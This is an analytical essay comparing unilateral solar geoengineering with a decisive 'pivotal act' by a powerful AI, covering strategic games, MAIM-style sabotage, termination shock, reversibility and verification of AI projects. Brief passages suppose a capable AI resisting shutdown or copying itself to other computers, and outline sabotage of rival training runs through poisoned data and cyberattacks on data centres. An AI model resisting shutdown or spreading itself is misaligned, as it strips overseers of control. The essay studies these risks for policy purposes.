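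A version with seven countries gave similar results. However, every country in the model knows exactly what the others want and what each intervention costs. CCCEP's *Engineering the planet’s temperature*, a plain-language account of the research, says that countries may also care about rainfall and that side effects such as acid rain could cause further disputes.

### A laboratory test

Abatayo, Bosetti and colleagues (2020), in *Solar geoengineering may lead to excessive cooling and high strategic uncertainty*, tested these ideas on 144 students at the University of Bologna. The students worked in pairs, with each pair standing for a country, and the instructions called the activity "production" and never mentioned the climate. In the main part, six pairs played together for 15 rounds. Two pairs wanted a total production of 2 units, two wanted 6 and two wanted 10. Each pair's earnings in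 a round were:

150 − 4 × (units it produced) − 10 × (distance of the total from its target)

The best total for the group was 6, but a pair that wanted 10 would keep adding units past that, because each extra unit cost it 4 and saved it 10.

In half the groups, pairs could only add to the total. The average total was 9.8, almost exactly what the free-driver theory predicts, and the pairs that wanted 10 contributed 86 per cent of it. These groups earned 82 per cent of the maximum they could have earned together.

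In the other groups, pairs could also produce negative units, at the same cost, to cancel units that others had produced. The average total fell to 5.97, which was nearly perfect, but the groups earned only 34 per cent of the maximum. The theoretical prediction was 67 per cent, which already allowed for the effort pairs would waste on cancelling one another out.

The total varied widely around its average. It was exactly 6 in only 4.4 per cent of rounds, zero or less in about 23 per cent, and 15 or more in about 16 per cent. The groups lost 44 per cent of the maximum by missing the best total, twice as much as they lost through wasted effort. Even the pairs with the moderate target saw their average earnings fall from 109 to 67.

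Abatayo and colleagues think restraint was partly to blame. In theory, the pairs with extreme targets should have pushed as hard as the rules allowed, which would have made the total predictable. Many held back, perhaps to avoid escalation, and the others had to guess by how much. When only two pairs played each other, the cost of missing the best total was just 8 per cent.

Twelve groups of students are a small sample, and the pairs could not negotiate with one another. Each round also started from scratch, whereas SAI builds up gradually. Parker and colleagues expect that one government could cool and another counter it for months or even years before either measurably affected the climate, which would give them time to talk. The swings would probably be milder in practice, though governments might use the time to build bigger fleets and wait for the other side to back down.

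### When a rival is about to deploy AI

Suppose a government has strong evidence that a rival will be able to deploy a very powerful AI within two years. The government could accept this, try to negotiate terms beforehand, or try to stop the rival by coercion.

Great powers seldom accept a serious loss of position quietly, but it does happen. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union when only the Americans had atomic bombs. Britain let the United States replace it as the leading power, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991 without a major war.

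An agreement would have to cover what the AI was for as well as whether it was safe. Few governments would object to a rival using AI to look for new medicines, but many would object to its using AI to prevent global catastrophes, because this could mean watching other countries or interfering with their weapons. A government might therefore oppose a pivotal act even if it was sure that the AI would do what its owner wanted. The agreement would also need a way to check that the owner was keeping to the terms.

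Attempts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons show what coercion can involve. Sanctions helped bring Iran to a deal in 2015. Stuxnet, a computer worm that experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked many of Iran's centrifuges but only delayed the programme. Sanctions would probably do less to a country as rich as the United States or China. Each coercive step also risks escalation.

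Counter-geoengineering, which would use warming to offset the cooling, has no obvious equivalent for AI, because a second powerful AI does not cancel out the first. If the fear is that people will lose control of such systems, a second one adds to the danger. A rival that wanted a technical way to stop the first AI would probably have to sabotage it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the major powers can already sabotage one another's AI projects and would do so if they felt threatened enough. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after Cold War mutual assured destruction. They think no major power would wait for a rival to build superintelligence, because it would threaten that power's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it.

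The process begins with espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues think that an undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. States also have to make it known that they are ready to stop a dangerous project, because a threat can't deter rivals who don't know about it.

If a project went ahead anyway, hackers or insiders could tamper with the training data or quietly degrade the training, so that the finished AI disappointed its makers. Training runs often have unpredictable results, which would help hide the sabotage. The next step would be an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant. Missile strikes would come after that, although Hendrycks and colleagues think these are likely to be unnecessary. In the worst case, states would threaten or attack targets unrelated to AI.

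A developer would struggle to protect itself. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. MAIM depends on this vulnerability, so Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in 1972. They also want states to spell out the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary AI service by mistake.

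*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats several objections that Mazarr, its author, and two colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, had raised earlier. They doubt that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would be good enough to justify starting a war, especially as there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state might be able to prevent a strike by reaching superintelligence first, which gives it a reason to hurry. The RAND researchers feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

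Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, each side promises to strike first, whereas the superpowers avoided war because each could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first.

*Superintelligence Strategy* partly answers these objections. A state does not need to destroy hundreds of buildings if it can ruin one training run, and the threat of sabotage might persuade rivals to accept inspections, which would give every state better intelligence about the others' projects. But sabotage deters less when it is harder to detect, because a developer that blames a failed training run on its own mistakes will try again. The answer also leaves open when a state should act.

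Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage, both contributors to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, disagree about whether a faster race would make this problem better or worse. Kreps thinks the main danger is a long, murky period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge one another, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous in itself, because competitors cut corners. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that leaders act on what they believe. Even if AI could never disarm a nuclear power, a government that feared it was about to do so might attack.

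Mazarr expects such fears to remain manageable, because superintelligence will probably arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance. Mazarr sees little sign that American or Chinese leaders expect a sudden defeat, and proposes that they promise not to attack each other's AI projects while making their own societies harder to damage. This is a good argument against preventive war if progress is gradual, but Mazarr accepts that a single decisive threshold could change the conclusion.

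### Why racing may defeat itself

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes that such a threshold exists. People who want the United States to race for superintelligence usually assume that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman grant both assumptions and argue that they make racing a mistake.

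If superintelligence would leave a rival defenceless, the rival has a strong reason to attack the project developing it. The rival would have to attack before the project is finished, because afterwards it could no longer deter the developer. Three things might prevent an attack, but none of them helps the developer much. The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing and the developer would not need to beat it. The developer might keep its progress secret, but a project that size would be very hard to hide. Or the rival might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side had time to be careful.

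Winning the race would also be dangerous. An AI able to overpower every army would be catastrophic if its makers lost control of it, and progressing fast enough to gain such a lead would leave them little time to learn how to control it. If they did keep control, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners, so the country might lose its democracy even if it had raced to protect democracy.

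Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint as long as it expects restraint from the other. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. In their example of a trust dilemma, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Let p be the chance that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Restraint is better when:

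10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9

A government would need only an 11 per cent chance that its rival would hold back to justify holding back itself. But that figure depends heavily on the low value assigned to winning. If a lone racer got 9 instead of 2, each side would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that the other would hold back, and if it got 11, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who thinks the risks of winning are small will not be persuaded.

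The argument also works best against people who fully accept its assumptions. Governments may be worried enough about superintelligence to fund a race but not sure enough of its power to risk a war. They could then race for years without anyone attacking, though they would still risk losing control.

### A game with one change

A small game shows when a rival would strike early. A first mover either holds back or deploys, and a rival then either accepts this or counters it. The rival can also strike before deployment by attacking the airfields or the data centres. The payoffs are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

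| Outcome | First mover | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| First mover holds back | 0 | 0 |
| First mover deploys, rival accepts | 5 | −10 |
| First mover deploys, rival counters successfully | −3 | −4 |
| First mover deploys, rival tries to counter and fails | 5 | −12 |
| Rival strikes before deployment | −5 | −6 |

In the SAI version, countering always works. After deployment, the rival would lose 10 by accepting and 4 by countering, so it would counter. The first mover can foresee this and holds back, because it would rather have 0 than −3. The rival has no reason to strike early, since it would lose 6 and gain nothing.

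The AI version has the same payoffs, but countering always fails once the first mover has deployed. After deployment, the rival would lose 10 by accepting and 12 by countering, so it would accept, and the first mover would therefore deploy. The rival expects this. It would lose 10 by waiting and 6 by striking first, so it strikes. It does so because it can no longer counter successfully after deployment, not because either side has become more aggressive.

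This can happen even when countering has some chance of working. If it works with probability s, the first mover expects 5 − 8s from deploying against a rival that counters, which is positive when s is below 62.5 per cent. At 60 per cent, for example, the first mover would deploy. The rival would lose 7.2 on average by countering afterwards and 6 by striking first, so it would still prefer to strike first.

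The first mover would lose 5 in an early strike, so it would do better to abandon the project if it saw the strike coming. MAIM is meant to produce this result. But the rival must be able to see that the project has stopped, and both sides must roughly agree on when a later response would become too unreliable. RAND's objection about the missing threshold is most serious here, because a rival that could not tell how much time it had left might strike too soon.

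Preventive war can still be unlikely even if the AI would be unstoppable. Suppose the rival would lose 10 if the first mover used its AI against it, and 6 if it struck early. If the rival thinks the first mover would use the AI this way with probability p, its expected loss from waiting is 10p, so striking first makes sense only if p is above 60 per cent. If retaliation raised the loss from an early strike to 9, p would have to exceed 90 per cent, and if the loss rose above 10, the rival would never strike. A believable promise of restraint would lower p, and a nuclear arsenal would raise the loss from attacking its owner.

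### Responding before or after

Opponents of SAI would not have to act immediately, because the programme that Smith and Wagner priced would cool the planet by only about 0.02°C in its first year. Other governments could watch the fleet grow, argue about it and impose sanctions years before the cooling became large. They could still end the programme after that, but they would have to do it gradually to avoid a termination shock.

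A decisive AI act might be over in a night, so opponents would have to respond before it happened. They would see only signs such as new data centres, and would have to guess what the AI could do and what its owner intended. They might attack a project that was harmless or would have failed anyway. Knowing this, the developer would have reason to hide its progress and act as soon as it could.

The contrast would be much weaker if AI gave its owner power only gradually, as Mazarr expects, because rivals could respond to each step. It would also be weaker for states with nuclear weapons if Fearon is right that their arsenals would survive, because they could still retaliate after the act. Most countries have no nuclear weapons and could not sabotage a superpower's AI project. They could join sanctions against an SAI programme while it was growing, but they might have no way to respond to a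 decisive AI act, before or after it.

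## Whether the act can be undone

Governments that wait to see how a lone actor's programme turns out are assuming that someone could correct a mistake afterwards. People call an act irreversible for at least four reasons, and a large dam can illustrate them all. First, an effect can persist. The reservoir may drown an ancient forest, which won't return when the water is drained. Second, stopping can do harm, as blowing up the dam would flood the towns downstream. Third, the political situation can change permanently. The dam's owner gains influence over everyone who needs the water, and nobody may be able to restore the old balance of power. Fourth, the act can rule out later choices, because a country with cheap hydroelectricity may never build other power stations.

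Most of SAI's direct effects would not persist. The sulphate falls out within a few years, and the temperature then climbs back. Extinctions and deaths from drought would be permanent. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, looked for ways SAI could contribute to a global catastrophe. They found no known way for its ecological effects alone to cause one, although nobody knows whether ecosystems would recover after an extreme deployment. They worried more about what would happen if SAI stopped.

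### Termination shock

Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, argue that a termination shock occurs only if the cooling is large, the stop is sudden, and the programme stays off for many months. They therefore reject the common claim that nobody can stop SAI once it has begun. According to CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026), four climate scientists repeated that claim in the Guardian in June, when they warned that geoengineering could not lapse for a century or more.

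Parker and Irvine judge what rate of warming is too fast by comparing it with ordinary global warming, which peaks at about 0.2°C per decade in an optimistic emissions scenario and 0.5°C in a very pessimistic one. They also estimate that about half of the masked warming would return within ten years of a sudden stop. The table applies this estimate to programmes of different sizes, with 0.2°C per decade as the limit.

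| Warming masked | Extra warming in the decade after a sudden stop | Time needed to phase out safely |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1°C | 0.05°C | None |
| 0.4°C | 0.2°C | None |
| 1°C | 0.5°C | 50 years |
| 2°C | 1°C | 100 years |

This adds to any warming that greenhouse gases are causing in the meantime. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* describes a scenario in which SAI starts in 2035, holds warming at 1.5°C for some decades and then stops for good. Temperatures rebound over about a decade, several times faster than they would have risen without SAI. In one study it cites, species would have to migrate almost three times as fast as under moderate warming to stay in suitable habitat.

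The world would have some time to resume the flights, however. If the aerosol has a lifetime of one year, 92 per cent of it remains a month after the last flight, and half after about eight months. The oceans also warm slowly. Parker and Irvine conclude that restarting within a few months would prevent any appreciable rise in temperature. Another study that SRM360 cites found that a one-year interruption would reduce the cooling by about 20 per cent, and that it would soon recover.

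### Whether backups would work

Parker and Irvine argue that any capable country could use those months to prevent a termination shock if it kept spare aircraft. To cause a shock, a terrorist group would have to disable most of a fleet of hundreds of aircraft, probably at many airfields, and the attack would work only if nobody replaced them.

A lack of money would seldom prevent countries from restarting solar geoengineering. Parker and Irvine assume that restarting would cost $50 billion, and calculate that the world economy would have to shrink by more than 90 per cent before this exceeded 1 per cent of the combined remaining output of the 20 largest economies. By comparison, the Second World War shrank Europe's economy by 21 per cent.

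They also think few people would choose a sudden stop, just as opponents of a nuclear power station would not want it to melt down. If several countries could maintain the cooling, a government that wanted to end it at once would have to force all of them to stop.

Tang and Kemp reply that a disaster big enough to stop the programme might disable the backups too. A solar storm like the one in 1859 could cut off electricity for months or years, damage satellites, and ground both the regular and spare aircraft. A nuclear war could add its own cooling to SAI's, and rapid heating would follow once both wore off. Governments struggling to feed survivors might not restart SAI in time.

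One model that Tang and Kemp cite puts the chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9 per cent a year. If that figure stayed the same for the 50 years it takes to phase out one degree of cooling, the chance of at least one such war would be:

1 − 0.991⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

The estimates they cite for the chance of a severe solar storm range from 0.46 to 20.3 per cent a decade, or 2 to 68 per cent over 50 years. Nobody knows how likely such a storm is, but even a small yearly risk adds up over the life of an SAI programme.

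Tang and Kemp also doubt that governments would restart SAI just because they could afford to. They cite an estimate that another 3 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have been worth $17.4 trillion and cost at most $120 billion, yet production stayed low.

In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon argues that backups could themselves cause a termination shock. A state with a spare fleet would be powerful, so its rivals would want fleets too. Each would then have a reason to sabotage the running programme and take control of the planet's temperature. The last step seems doubtful, since the saboteur would risk a war and a termination shock at home. But states that distrustful would find it hard to cooperate on backups for decades.

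The two sides agree more than they seem to. Parker and Irvine accept that a global catastrophe could make the backups fail, and Tang and Kemp accept that only the worst disasters and the largest programmes raise this danger. They disagree mainly about how sensibly governments would behave in a crisis.

If one country had acted alone, I would side with the pessimists.

Parker and Irvine's reassuring conclusion assumes an agreement among a few powerful countries. Anthony Jones, a climate researcher quoted in McSweeney's *Solar geoengineering* (2018), pointed out that deploying without global consent would make an early end to the programme more likely. Rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate, according to the Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), but if few countries can start a large programme, there might also be few able to take it over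 if the country running it stopped.

Spreading the capacity for SAI more widely better protects the world against a sudden stop, but it also leaves a country harmed by the programme less able to end it. Parker and Irvine admit that if nobody can end SAI alone, the people it harms may be unable to end it at all, especially if they are poor.

### A programme designed to end

Keith and MacMartin (2015), in *A Temporary, Moderate and Responsive Scenario for Solar Geoengineering*, argue that critics often blame SAI itself for the faults of particular plans. Their own plan offsets half of the growth in the warming effect of human activity, the same goal whose cost Smith and Wagner estimated, and eventually phases SAI out. In their example, which starts in 2020 and assumes mid-range emissions, SAI delays 2°C of warming from 2055 to 2068 and delays 2.5°C by 32 years. A summary by the Long Now Foundation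 (2015) gives 2200 as Keith's date for ending the programme.

The operator would adjust the dose as it learned more. If the damage to the ozone layer was worse than expected, for example, the operator could stop, wind the programme down or switch to a different particle. Starting small would also reduce the harm from surprises. But while scientists could measure the effect on sunlight and ozone fairly quickly, they might need decades to tell a change in one region's rainfall from ordinary variation in the weather. A country in a drought would probably have to respond before scientists knew whether the programme had caused it.

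Temporary geoengineering can also last a very long time. MacMartin, Caldeira and Keith, in *Solar Geoengineering to Limit the Rate of Temperature Change*, found that holding warming to 0.1°C per decade would take 160 years of geoengineering with moderate emissions, and nearly twice as long with higher emissions. No government can promise what its successors will do over that time. Sanderson, Baur and colleagues (2026) note that the climate normally responds too slowly for a sudden change of policy to matter much, but that it would respond to changes in solar geoengineering within years. This would help a careful operator correct mistakes, but a reckless operator's mistakes would also take effect quickly.

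Keith and MacMartin assume a single planner who wants the best for the whole world, an assumption they call unrealistic. A free-driver would have little reason to stop at half.

### From buying time to dependence

Almost everyone who writes about SAI agrees that it should not replace emission cuts. Clark (2025), in *Solar geoengineering, delay, and addiction*, argues that the usual case for SAI nevertheless supports slower cuts. The usual case is that governments should adopt policies that reduce costs unless they have an important reason not to, and that safe SAI would reduce the costs of warming. But a slower move away from fossil fuels would also reduce costs if something prevented the extra emissions from doing harm, as SAI is meant to do. The same reasoning therefore recommends SAI and slower cuts together. The argument that SAI would help the poor supports the same combination, because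 the poor also benefit from cheap steel, concrete and shipping.

Economic models agree. In one that Clark discusses, adding solar geoengineering raises the best peak level of carbon in the atmosphere by 70 billion tonnes. A tonne of carbon makes about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and Clark assumes that 45 per cent of what people emit stays in the air. The extra emissions in billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide are then:

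70 × 3.67 ÷ 0.45 ≈ 570

Clark rounds this to 600 billion tonnes, or about 15 years of emissions at today's rate. Later generations would have to remove the extra gas or keep SAI going for longer. Machines that captured 30 billion tonnes a year from the air, the most that some models assume, would need more than half the energy the world now uses and would still take 20 years to remove the 600 billion tonnes. Skeptical Science estimates that removing enough carbon to reverse 0.1°C of warming would cost tens of trillions of dollars.

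Clark compares dependence on solar geoengineering to opioid addiction, which harms people both through withdrawal and by making them organise their lives around the drug. Termination shock would be the withdrawal. The huge effort to remove carbon would be like organising life around the drug, because it would take energy and labour away from everything else.

This argument is about what the case for SAI implies, and governments may not follow it. Clark opposes using SAI to put off emission cuts, not SAI itself. A defender could also reply that SAI is too uncertain to justify any delay, but that reply would get weaker as research made SAI look safer. McKinnon (2018), in *Sleepwalking into lock-in?*, warned that research alone could commit the world to deployment, so dependence might start before the first flight.

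### What a halt to AI would require

Suppose a company or state has used its AI to disable every other advanced AI project. The projects' owners could rebuild their data centres in a few years, but nobody could bring back anyone who died in the attack or in a war that followed it. If the AI turned out to be misaligned, there might be no one left to undo anything. SAI could hardly have that result, except perhaps if a termination shock hit a world that another disaster had already ruined.

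Ending the halt could do harm too, for much the same reason that ending SAI could. The act would remove the rival projects but not the knowledge of how to build them. Somebody would have to go on watching chip factories, data centres and researchers, and shutting down new projects. In the meantime, chips and algorithms might keep improving. Suppose that a catastrophic AI costs $10 billion to build on the day of the act, and that the cost halves every year. Ten years later it would be:

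$10 billion ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ $10 million

The drop from the first price to the second would increase the number of organisations able to pay from a few companies and governments to thousands. These figures are invented. If enforcement lapsed at that point, the danger would return much worse than before, just as a termination shock is worse if emissions have continued while the sulphate was cooling the planet. The cost would fall more slowly if the enforcer also restricted chip-making and research on algorithms, but it would then have to police far more people.

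*Please don't win the AI race*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that governments could enforce a moratorium because training AI takes so much computing power, but that the work would probably take years. Enforcement would become harder as dangerous systems came to need less hardware. *Slowing AI* points out that a temporary ban on only the largest training runs would let other labs catch up with the leaders. More labs would then be racing when the ban ended, and they would find it harder to agree to slow down again.

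After a lapse in SAI, sulphate already in the stratosphere would go on cooling the planet for months. A halt to AI would have no lingering effect if it lapsed, so the enforcer would have to restore it before somebody built a dangerous system. That might take a year or more for a developer starting from nothing, but no time at all for one that had secretly prepared.

In one respect, though, the halt might be easier to end. To end a large SAI programme safely, the world would have to phase it out over decades or remove enormous amounts of carbon dioxide. If researchers solved alignment during the halt, they could publish the solution, and copying it would cost almost nothing, though other developers would still have to use it. The company in charge would also have a motive to claim the problem was still unsolved, since it would lose its monopoly when the halt ended. And with no rivals to fear,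 it might work on alignment less urgently, as a government might cut emissions less urgently once SAI had cooled the planet.

### How much time it would buy

*A Pivotal Act AI might not buy a lot of time*, a LessWrong post, argues that people could still have to hurry even if the act permanently removed all outside competition. It imagines a project that makes its members more intelligent in successive generations. The members build a limited AI that runs their minds as software and protects them from every rival, so they seem to have unlimited time. By majority vote, they can launch a far more powerful AI that would reshape the world. They can also vote to strip members of their say.

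Then the newest generation realises that the latest improvement has changed its values. If the others find out, they may take away its vote. Its best chance of shaping the future is to get the powerful AI launched soon, using a popular design that nobody has examined properly. Its members are the cleverest people in the project and probably the most persuasive, so they may well succeed.

According to the post, this would be dangerous because building an AI that pursues a chosen goal takes a different skill from judging whether the goal is good. One example is a well-known proposal for an AI guided by what humanity would want on reflection. One version of it would have given extra influence to people who want to hurt others, and nobody noticed for years.

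The post's second example is simpler and involves no enhanced minds. Suppose the public controls the limited AI and can launch the powerful one with a two-thirds vote. If 70 per cent support a particular design but their share is falling by one point a year, they have about three years before they lose the power to launch it. They may decide to launch it untested rather than let people with different values choose.

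Neither example shows that this is likely, and a patient group with good rules might avoid it. But the problem would be hard to remove entirely, because whoever is in charge can expect to lose control eventually. Arbital's fifty researchers, running as very fast software, would have plenty of time to quarrel as well as to think.

### Who could give the power back

A government that regretted starting SAI could ground its aircraft or hand them to an international body, and it would then lose most of the influence the aircraft had given it. Other countries might still resent it, and some might have built their own fleets, but the balance of power would be much as it was before.

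A company that had shut down every other AI project would find it harder to undo what it had done. If it let its former rivals restart, they would have good reason to build defences against it or to try to disable it first. Its leaders might also fear prison. So even leaders who had meant to hold power only briefly could come to think that giving it up was too dangerous for themselves and for the world.

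Handing everything to a public authority would not fully solve this. A company could keep a copy of its AI's weights, the numbers that determine how the AI behaves, after handing them over. The authority would also acquire a system for finding and stopping forbidden research anywhere in the world, which later governments might use against dissidents. A rule could require the authority's power to expire on a fixed date, but only people strong enough to resist whoever held that power could enforce the rule.

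### Recalling a model and losing control of one

Ordinary commercial AI is much easier to withdraw. Anthropic was able to withdraw its two models in June 2026 because customers used them through the company's own computers. A recall cannot undo what people have already done with a model, such as writing code or carrying out attacks, but it stops further use.

A developer can't undo a deployment once outsiders have the weights. They can run the model on their own machines and make more copies, and nobody can be sure of finding every copy. Sulphate leaves the atmosphere without anyone removing it, but a stolen file still works just as well after ten years. It may matter less by then, because newer models and better defences will have overtaken it.

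A stolen model still depends on whoever runs it, and the police can arrest that person. Losing control of a more capable system would be worse, because it might resist being shut down or copy itself to other computers. If it were acting for itself, and perhaps improving itself, it could become harder to stop the longer it was free.

This makes mistakes much more harmful with a pivotal act than with SAI. A cautious operator could cool the planet by a tenth of a degree, observe the effects and stop without a termination shock. Nobody could try out a pivotal act this way. A developer could test its AI in a laboratory, but if it disabled a tenth of its rivals' data centres as a trial, the rivals would know it planned to disable the rest.

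## What others could verify

A government deciding whether to tolerate another country's SAI programme or AI project needs to know whether anything is happening, who is doing it, which effects it caused and what the actor intends to do next. Outsiders could detect a large SAI programme and identify who runs it fairly well, but they would struggle to trace its effects. With AI, they would struggle most to learn what is happening inside the data centres and what the owner intends.

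### Seeing an SAI programme

A large injection would be very hard to hide. In January 2022 the Hunga Tonga volcano put roughly half a million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, and satellites measured the gas within days. The programme that Smith and Wagner priced would release less than half as much in its first year, but about six times as much in its fifteenth. By then satellites would show a persistent haze that no volcanic eruption could explain.

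The start of the programme would be less obvious from space. Each flight would release only 50 tonnes, and the first year's total is comparable to what natural sources supply between big eruptions. Small eruptions and wildfire smoke also sometimes thicken the layer. Balloons can carry instruments through the layer to count the droplets and measure their size. Research aircraft can collect droplets for chemical analysis, which is how scientists have found metals from burnt-up spacecraft in them. But a balloon or an aircraft samples only a small part of the sky. A five-tonne release from a modified business jet would be about a hundred-thousandth of Hunga Tonga's output, and nobody would find it by measuring the stratosphere.

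The aircraft would be much better evidence of who was responsible than the haze, which spreads too widely to identify the culprit on its own. Smith and Wagner's programme needs about 11 flights a day in its first year and 164 a day in its fifteenth, from bases in both hemispheres. Other governments could photograph the runways, track the flights and watch for large shipments of sulphur. A state might pass off a few flights as military exercises, but it could not disguise the number needed to cool the planet that way.

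The effects are much harder to establish. The world's average temperature varies naturally by about 0.1°C from one year to the next, or five times the cooling that the programme would produce in its first year. Rainfall in a single region varies far more. Suppose SAI reduces a region's average rainfall by 5 per cent, and that yearly rainfall there has a standard deviation, a measure of its usual spread, of 15 per cent. Averaging over n years reduces the random error to 15/√n. If scientists want the change to be at least twice the error before they call it real, they need:

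2 × 15/√n ≤ 5, or n ≥ 36

Even if observers knew the earlier average rainfall exactly and nothing else was changing, they would have only about an even chance of detecting the change after 36 years. A 10 per cent fall would take nine years to detect. In practice, greenhouse gases would be altering rainfall at the same time.

Blaming SAI for one particular drought is harder still. If SAI raised the yearly chance of a severe drought from 5 to 6 per cent, five out of every six droughts would have happened anyway, and nobody could tell which one SAI had caused. People would also disagree about the right comparison. The farmers might use the climate before the flights began, while the deployer would use the hotter world that emissions would have caused by now without SAI, in which droughts might have been even more common.

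### Blame without proof

This uncertainty could cause conflict even if the deployer hid nothing. Suppose twenty farming regions each have an independent 5 per cent chance of a severe drought in any year. The chance that at least one of them has a drought in the programme's first year is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

There would probably be a drought somewhere even if SAI had no effect on rainfall, and everyone would know who was deploying it. Neither the victims nor the deployer could prove whether SAI had caused the drought. A government with hungry citizens might find it convenient to blame the foreign deployer, and it might sincerely believe the charge.

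People already accuse others of manipulating the weather. *Managing the Security Risks of Geoengineering* (Sikorsky and Ellison, 2025) reports that Iranian politicians regularly accuse Israel and other enemies of stealing Iran's rain, and that a Chinese disinformation campaign blamed the 2023 Maui wildfires on an American "weather weapon". People also wrongly blamed cloud seeding, an older method of encouraging rain, for floods in Brazil, Kenya, the United Arab Emirates and Zimbabwe. Such accusations would be much more believable if somebody really were altering the climate.

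Publishing the dates and sizes of the injections would let independent scientists refute some false claims, such as that the flights caused a flood that happened before they began. But public hostility can discourage openness. After opponents stopped a planned experiment in Sweden in 2021, David Keith said that next time "we won't be open in the same way". Sikorsky and Ellison consider this the wrong lesson. They point to a 2024 test of a different method, spraying sea salt to brighten clouds, in Alameda, California. The city council learned the details only after the test had started, and then shut it down.

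The deployer's future plans would also be uncertain, but its equipment would limit how quickly it could expand. A fleet that can carry 3 million tonnes a year cannot suddenly carry 10 million, and other countries could watch a larger fleet being built for years. But they might get no warning if the deployer decided to stop flying.

### Seeing an AI project

Big AI projects are also easy to notice. A large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, and its owner has to buy chips from a few manufacturers. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Other governments can therefore usually tell that a project exists and who owns it.

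Outside observers cannot tell from a photograph whether chips are training a new model, serving customers or helping researchers design the next system. A company can also use a model internally long before releasing it. A state that relied on MAIM's threat of sabotage would need to know what the chips and models were being used for before it acted.

Tracing effects can also be difficult. An AI that carries out a cyberattack may leave records that investigators can follow, which is better evidence than they could get about the cause of a drought. But a skilled attacker may erase the records or plant false ones. The AI owner's intentions are harder to judge than an SAI operator's, because the owner can use the same model to search for new medicines or for weaknesses in a rival's defences.

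Drawing on a 2025 study of AI verification by Baker and colleagues, Patell and Guest write that a worried rival would want to check both that the AI systems it knows about lack the ability or disposition to threaten it and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. Both claims are hard to prove because they assert that something is absent.

### Five ways of checking

Chip accounting would follow every advanced chip from the factory to a data centre, so that missing chips would reveal a secret project. But a small error in the accounts could conceal a lot of computing power. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and that a chip capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. With 100,000 chips, the training takes:

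10²⁷ ÷ (10⁵ × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 290 days

If a country had ten million such chips, accounts that were 99 per cent accurate could still omit 100,000 of them. Better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed. Even perfect accounts would not show what anyone was doing with the chips.

Inspectors could visit the data centres, count the chips and compare the electricity used with the work the operator has declared. A good precedent is New START, a nuclear treaty which let the United States and Russia inspect each other's missile bases up to 18 times a year. But an operator can delete a model or send it elsewhere over a network before inspectors arrive, which is easier than moving a missile silo. Continuous monitoring would make it harder to delete or move a model unnoticed. Inspectors who could read the code would learn much more, but they might also take the developer's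 secrets back to their own countries.

Measures built into the chips could monitor a data centre between visits. One proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, would use devices on the hardware to enforce agreed limits. A device might block a chip from joining a very large training run unless two governments had approved it, much as electronic locks prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. This could show that a run had stayed within an agreed size, but not whether the resulting model was harmless, and it would not cover chips without the devices. Patell and Guest report an estimate that the technology might take "several years" to develop.

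Whistleblowers can reveal plans that sensors would miss. In the 1970s and 1980s Western intelligence agencies failed to grasp the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, which defectors later described to them. But the absence of whistleblowers is weak evidence that there is no secret project, especially if few people would know about it. Suppose each member of a project has a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year is about 86 per cent with 1,000 members, but only about 10 per cent with 50. A company that used AI to do most of its research could keep its most sensitive projects to a very small team, so whistleblowing may become less reliable when rivals most need it.

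Evaluators working inside a company can examine unreleased models, read internal data and question the staff, so they have the best chance of finding out how fast a developer is progressing and how it uses its own systems. They may still miss a project the company hides, and other people have to trust their conclusions. A recent evaluation of Anthropic shows that this kind of access can achieve a lot, though little of the evidence may reach the public.

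### METR's findings and Anthropic's redactions

METR is a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power and the use of AI in research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, but would not have been surprised if the figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

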